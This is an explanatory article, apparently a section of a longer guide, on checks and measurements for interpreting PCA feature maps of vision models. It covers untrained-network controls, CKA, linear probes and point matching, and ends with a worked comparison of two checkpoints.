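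*Jolia* instead mainly tests whether a linear classifier can detect medical findings, such as a liver cyst, from vectors that summarise a scan. The table shows AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to one without it. Guessing gives 50 percent. The baseline has the same image encoder as Jolia but learned only from whole reports.

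| Test data | Merlin | Baseline | Jolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, Merlin's dataset | 82.93 | 81.66 | 83.59 |
| Abdomen, another hospital | 72.75 | 75.01 | 77.39 |
| Chest, CT-RATE | 76.59 | 85.48 | 86.44 |
| Chest, another hospital | 81.55 | 87.53 | 89.06 |

Jolia has the highest score in every row, which supports the claim that its training method improves the detection of findings. But this doesn't establish that the improvement comes from separating organs. In a version with a different image encoder, grouping the report content by anatomy raised the average score from 82.27 to 83.90. Grouping it by automatic clustering raised the score to 83.36, about two thirds of that gain.

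Jolia's attention maps concentrate on the right region for most organs, but for the pancreas and spleen they spread to neighbouring organs. Smaller organs may therefore not be separated as clearly as the heart, bones and liver are in the PCA map.

Merlin is the clearest example of a mismatch between how a model's map looks and how well the model scores. Its map shows little spatial structure, but on its own dataset it detects findings better than the baseline, whose map looks more structured. The gap is much larger when the models must pick the right report for an abdominal scan from 100 candidates. Merlin is right 64.0 percent of the time, Jolia 43.7 percent and the baseline 41.4 percent. Merlin also learned from patients' health records, which may have helped. On chest scans, which weren't part of its training, it is right only 4.5 percent of the time. The baseline reaches 35.3 percent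 on those scans, while Jolia, whose map is more coherent than the baseline's, reaches 29.8 percent.

In both DINOv3 and Jolia, the developers judged their own models' maps without independent viewers. These visual comparisons therefore don't show how reliably people can judge PCA maps, or whether viewers who didn't know which model produced each map would rank them the same way.

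## Which checks and measurements should accompany a PCA map?

A PCA map should come with checks that separate what the network learned from the effects of the photograph, the fit and the display. Comparing two maps also requires measurements on the full feature vectors. Most of these checks and measurements use features the analyst has already extracted. The table lists them in a workable order.

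| Step | What the analyst does | False reading it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the images, layer and colour rule before drawing anything | A difference that comes from picking the best-looking pictures |
| 2 | Check the token norms and each component's explained variance | Outlier tokens or amplified noise taken for spatial structure |
| 3 | Redraw with another scaling and refit on other images | A pattern that depends on one scaling or one photograph |
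| 4 | Draw the same map from pixels, a blank image and simulated smooth features | Colour, position or smoothness taken for recognition of objects |
| 5 | Draw the same map from an untrained copy of the network | An effect of the architecture taken for learning |
| 6 | Compare the similarities between all pairs of positions | A change of sign, order or colour taken for a change in the features |
| 7 | Run a linear probe and a point-matching test on new images | A change in appearance taken for a gain or loss of information |

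Choosing in advance matters because developers usually know their models' scores when they look at the maps. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), which presents the LingBot-Vision model, claims that the differences in its PCA maps "anticipate the quantitative gaps" in its later tests. Showing this would require viewers to rank the models from the maps before seeing any scores. Leutenegger took a similar precaution in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which compares networks with brain scans. He wrote down 88 predictions before the relevant analyses and reported all of them, including the 24 that failed.

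### Other scalings and other images

*What DINO saw* (2026) compares maps of the same features with and without dividing each channel by its standard deviation. This scaling makes position signals less visible, especially in microscope images, which are unlike the photographs the models learned from. According to the paper, a seemingly correct scaling could hide a position signal that is still in the features. If a pattern appears under only one scaling, the analyst should show both maps.

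To test whether the components depend on the photograph, the analyst can split a set of images into two halves and fit PCA to each. If V₁ and V₂ hold the two sets of three components, their overlap is

‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / 3.

The overlap is 1 if both sets of components span the same three-dimensional space, and averages about 0.004 for random directions in 768 channels. The components' signs and order don't affect it. If the overlap is low, the colours describe variation within particular images and can't support a general claim about the layer. A position signal common to all images would also produce a high overlap, so a high value doesn't show that the components represent objects.

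### Pixels, position and smoothness

As a control, the analyst can run the same PCA code on the raw image patches, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 768 numbers, as many as a token in the base-size transformer. A simpler control uses only each patch's average colour. If a brown dog stands out from green grass in these maps too, its outline in the feature map is no evidence of object recognition. A photograph in which the dog and the background have similar colours would be a better test.

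Simple controls can be hard to beat. Leutenegger tested how well various features predict activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. A baseline that used only brightness and local contrast predicted this activity better than every network in both of his datasets. On the finest grid, the baseline had 128 numbers per image, compared with 2,048 for his small convolutional networks.

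A blank image helps reveal position signals, because any pattern in its map must come from the position vectors or from edge effects. *What DINO saw* includes maps of images with very little content for this purpose. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) estimates the part of each token that depends on its position and runs PCA on that part alone, layer by layer. An analyst could also subtract this part from the tokens and redraw the original map.

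To control for smoothness, the analyst can simulate features from the real ones. A Fourier transform splits each channel into waves across the grid. The analyst shifts each wave by a random amount, the same in every channel, and adds the waves back together. This preserves the smoothness of each channel and the covariances between channels, but scrambles the outlines. The simulated features have exactly the same principal components and explained variances as the real ones, so explained variance can't be used to tell them apart.

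The analyst can measure how well a score map matches a hand-drawn outline of the object, then do the same for 99 simulated maps. If the real map were no different from the simulated ones, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of matching better than all of them. The simulation treats opposite edges of the grid as neighbours, which distorts gradients that run across the whole image.

Another useful check is whether a test can detect a real boundary. Frichot and colleagues simulated some populations with only smooth genetic variation and others that also had a barrier between two groups. With the barrier, the first component had a visible jump in the right place, but a plot of the first two components still showed a continuous horseshoe. If one plot shows no boundary, that is therefore only weak evidence that the features have none.

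### What an untrained network can show

The idea of comparing a picture with one from an untrained network comes from research on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a network's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the learned weights with random ones. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. A useful saliency map should change in both cases.

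Randomising an ImageNet classifier's weights from the top layer down barely changed the saliency maps produced by Guided Backpropagation, a popular method. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. With another method, a bird remained recognisable in the map after several blocks had random weights, although the map's signed values had almost no correlation with the original ones. Someone comparing the pictures by eye would have missed this change.

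In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned what passing or failing the test means. They pointed out that when a picture contains a single digit, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight that digit. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. They concluded that the test depends on the task and may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

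Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise gets some of the best scores on these checks, because two unrelated noise pictures have almost nothing in common. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' spatial pattern in place. Randomising layers 7 to 12 wouldn't change a PCA map of layer 6, so the control must randomise layer 6 and everything below it. The label test doesn't apply to models such as DINO, which learn without labels.

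Bakken and colleagues ran the weight test on their PCA maps. With random weights, VGG16 gave completely different pictures, which they describe as "scrambled" on their code page, so the maps depend on the learned weights. But they used only a few photographs and judged the result by eye. Random weights also change the earlier activations used to dim parts of the pictures, so the scrambling may not come from the principal components alone.

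Other evidence shows that random weights can preserve much of an image's layout. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all channels at each position, marked the positions above the average and drew a box around them. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes.

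| Network | Photographs | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds (CUB-200) | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Vision transformer, base size | ImageNet | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| Vision transformer, base size | Birds (CUB-200) | 48.6 | 31.9 |

These figures need caution because many of the photographs contain one large object, so even a box around the whole image would often count as correct. Cao and Wu suggest that plain backgrounds activate fewer channels because ReLU sets negative values to zero. This can't be the full explanation, because the random ResNet did even better on the birds, at 51.6 percent, with softplus, a similar function that never gives exactly zero.

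Summing all channels projects the features onto one fixed direction. If the features vary strongly along that direction, a PCA map of an untrained convolutional network can show an object's outline. This is compatible with Bakken and colleagues' result, because a map can show a rough outline while its colours are otherwise meaningless. An outline that also appears with random weights is not evidence of learning, but matching colours on the heads of different dogs could still be evidence of it.

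An untrained control network also needs its batch normalisation averages set. Batch normalisation layers rescale each channel using averages collected in training. Before training, these averages have their default values, so the layers do nothing. Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) notes this and therefore also tests a version whose averages were set by passing 50 batches of images through the network.

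That earlier paper, also by Leutenegger, reported that an untrained network resembled V1 more closely than a trained one. He later traced this to the treatment of the brain data. In a second dataset with its standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. When he left in a response pattern common to all images, the untrained network came out ahead in all eight subjects, but in only one of the 28 analyses. For PCA maps, the analyst should centre and scale the activations of the trained and untrained networks in the same way, and try several sets of random weights.

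### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret or reproduce a map:

- **Layer and vectors:** for example, the tokens after the final normalisation or the keys of layer 11, with the input size and grid size
- **Fit set:** the images and positions used to compute the components
- **Components:** which ones the map shows, and the explained variance of each
- **Scaling:** any rescaling before PCA, and the score range behind each colour
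- **Colour rule:** how the analyst chose the signs, the order and the colours
- **Enlargement:** smooth interpolation or plain squares
- **Choice of images:** random, fixed in advance or selected by eye.

Tandon and colleagues report most of these details for their retriever maps. They used 384-channel tokens on a 16-by-16 grid after the final normalisation, and enlarged the maps without interpolation. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) is similarly specific. It divides each patch vector by its length, selects the foreground with a median threshold, fits three components to the foreground patches and clips the colours at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

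*VISReg* (2026) matches colours between two models by computing the nine correlations between their score maps and pairing the components to maximise the total absolute correlation. This removes arbitrary differences in component order, but it pairs every component even when the match is poor. If the three matched correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the third colour means something different in each map, so the matched correlations should be reported with the maps.

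*Variation-aware Temporal Correspondence for Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (2026) fits PCA separately for each method and video, so colours aren't matched across maps. It tells readers to compare how coherent and stable the regions are instead of their exact colours. That restriction is suitable, though judging coherence by eye isn't a measurement.

### Comparing Gram matrices

Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of two models for the same N positions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between them, if each table is treated as one long vector:

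CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

For centred feature matrices X and Y, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) equals ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) and lies between 0 and 1. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) explains that it doesn't change if the analyst shifts all of a model's vectors together, rotates its channels or multiplies all the vectors by one number. *MIPIC* (2026) gives an equivalent formula based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence.

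If both tables are first divided by their norms, their squared differences sum to 2 − 2 × CKA, so CKA measures the total difference between the scaled tables. The individual differences also show where the models differ. The analyst can add up the squared differences in each row and color the corresponding position by the total, which gives a map with no arbitrary signs or component order.

CKA can be high despite an important change. In the earlier example with two rows and four columns, the two models have the same first three components but completely different fourth ones. Their CKA is still 0.99, because CKA weights each component by the square of its variance. Their Procrustes similarity, which measures the match after the best rotation, is 0.94. CKA can also fall when the linearly readable information is unchanged. In the 2-by-2 example, multiplying one channel by 4 lowers it to 0.58.

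Outlier tokens have an even larger effect. In the earlier 10-by-10 grid, the two outliers had norm 20 and the other tokens norm 1. Two models with the same outliers have a CKA of 0.97 even if one separates left from right and the other top from bottom. If both separate left from right but their outliers lie on different patches, their CKA is only 0.03. Outliers should therefore be masked or rescaled before computing CKA.

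CKA can also be high for unrelated features if there are too few positions. If each model's features are independent random noise in 768 channels, the expected CKA is about 0.80 with 196 positions (one image) and about 0.16 with 3,920 positions (20 images). *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) gives a corrected formula that removes most of this inflation by adjusting for each item's similarity with itself. The correction isn't exact, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that neither CKA nor Procrustes similarity has an unbiased estimator.

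The correction also doesn't remove similarity caused by smoothness. If similarity between positions falls with distance in the same way in two networks, their CKA on the ring of eight positions would be 1, whatever their channels represent. As a control, the analyst can compute CKA between model A's features for one photograph and model B's features for another, which should be clearly lower than CKA for the same photograph.

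Several papers describe further problems:

- **Noise.** According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce CKA to roughly √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of signal dimensions and P the number of observations. For 3 dimensions and 196 positions, this is 0.12.
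- **Sampling.** *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a biased choice of units gives the wrong value however many the analyst adds, and that CKA also depends on the choice of inputs. If 90 percent of the patches are background, the score mainly describes background.
- **Missing units.** *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample few inputs and neurons. This is mostly a problem for brain recordings, because a network's channels are all available.
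- **Choice of similarity.** In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), the linear version above was stable with 10,000 images. A version that emphasises close neighbours varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity measures agree with how networks behave. The tests involved deleting important directions, varying the random starting weights and measuring accuracy on unfamiliar data. CKA and canonical correlation analysis often did poorly, while Procrustes did consistently well. Different measures can still agree on a broad pattern. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), CKA exaggerated the match in some brain areas and understated it in others, but its results correlated at 0.91 with those from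 a method based on pairwise dissimilarities.

### Linear probes and point matching

For segmentation, a linear probe learns to predict the class of each patch from its frozen feature vector. If the probe predicts well on new images, the features contain class information that a weighted sum can recover. A failure shows only that this probe couldn't recover the information from the available training data. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information.

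A useful check is to train the probe twice, once on all channels and once on the three scores in the map, as Jamzad and colleagues did for tissue types. The gap in accuracy shows how much class information the map omits. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* suggests testing sensitivity to the deletion of principal components as a check on visualisations. The analyst could remove the three displayed components and train the probe again. If accuracy hardly changes, the visible pattern isn't necessary for the task. Probes trained on raw pixels and on the activations of an untrained network provide baselines.

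Point matching needs no training. For each marked point in one image, such as a dog's left ear, the program finds the most similar patch in a second image and checks whether it lies near the matching point. Label propagation applies the same idea to video, carrying an object's outline from one frame to the next. These tests show whether distances between vectors are useful without further training. The vectors can fail them even if a trained layer could recover the right answer. Position information in the vectors can also raise the matching score if both animals stand in the same place in their images. Mirroring one image reduces that risk for points with no left or right, such as the nose.

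### Other ways to picture a layer

Other pictures avoid some limits of PCA maps but have costs of their own.

| Picture | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one chosen position | Uses the full vectors, without fitting components | Shows relations to only one patch, so the choice of patch matters |
| Clustering | Can use all channels and show more than three groups | Draws borders even through a smooth gradient |
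| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Describes each position as a sum of parts that can't cancel out | Needs non-negative features, and the result can depend on the starting values |
| Sparse autoencoder | Can find more directions than there are channels, with few active at each position | Needs training on many images and gives thousands of maps, with some reconstruction error |

*FeatLens*, an online tool, draws PCA maps, similarity maps and clusters for any layer of a vision model. A user can click the image to choose another patch for the similarity map. To compare models fairly, the analyst should fix the patches beforehand.

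Clusters can look more certain than they are. Suppose the features change steadily from left to right across an image. K-means, a common clustering method, will divide the image into four equal bands if it is set to find four groups. These bands account for 94 percent of the variance, even though the features contain no borders.

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the feature matrix as a product of two matrices without negative entries, so it suits activations after a ReLU. Transformer tokens contain negative values, so they would need adjusting first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Separately trained dictionaries don't have matching entries, so comparing two models with them raises the alignment problem again.

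### A worked case: two checkpoints

Suppose an analyst compares PCA maps from two checkpoints of a vision transformer. A dog stands out clearly from the grass in the earlier checkpoint's map but is hard to see in the later one, which is blotchy. The analyst has chosen 50 photographs at random and fixed the layer, scaling and colour rule in advance.

The analyst first checks the token norms. If a few tokens in the later checkpoint have very large norms, and the dog reappears once they are masked, those tokens caused the visible difference, and the analyst can continue with the ordinary ones. If the difference appears in only three of the 50 photographs, it doesn't support a general claim about the checkpoints.

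The controls show what kind of pattern was lost. If the dog also stands out in the pixel map, the earlier checkpoint may have separated it by colour. If an untrained copy gives the same outline, the outline wasn't evidence of learning. In either case, the later checkpoint may have changed without becoming worse at recognising dogs.

The measurements then distinguish between the remaining explanations. The numbers below are invented. Arrows point from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, probe scores are for segmentation and out of 100, and the last column gives the percentage of points matched correctly.

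| CKA | Probe, all channels | Probe, three scores | Points matched | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 → 50 | 35 → 35 | 60 → 60 | The maps probably differ only in display |
| 0.75 | 50 → 50 | 35 → 15 | 60 → 59 | The classes are still readable, but the three components no longer show them |
| 0.60 | 50 → 50 | 35 → 32 | 60 → 42 | The distances have changed, but a linear layer can still read the classes |
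| 0.50 | 50 → 38 | 35 → 20 | 60 → 40 | A linear layer can recover less about the classes |
| 0.80 | 50 → 49 | 35 → 33 | 60 → 58 | Undecided if repeated runs vary by 2 points or more |

To confirm the explanation for the first verdict, the analyst can draw both maps with matching component signs, order and colour ranges. The difference should then disappear. For the second verdict, the analyst can plot components 4 and 5 separately, as the dog may reappear in one of them.

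The fourth verdict doesn't establish whether the information is gone or only harder to read, but a small nonlinear probe can help decide. If the probe scores 50 at both checkpoints, the later features still contain the information, but in a form that a linear layer can't fully use. If it also drops to 38, the information is more likely to be gone, though a stronger probe or more training data might recover some of it.
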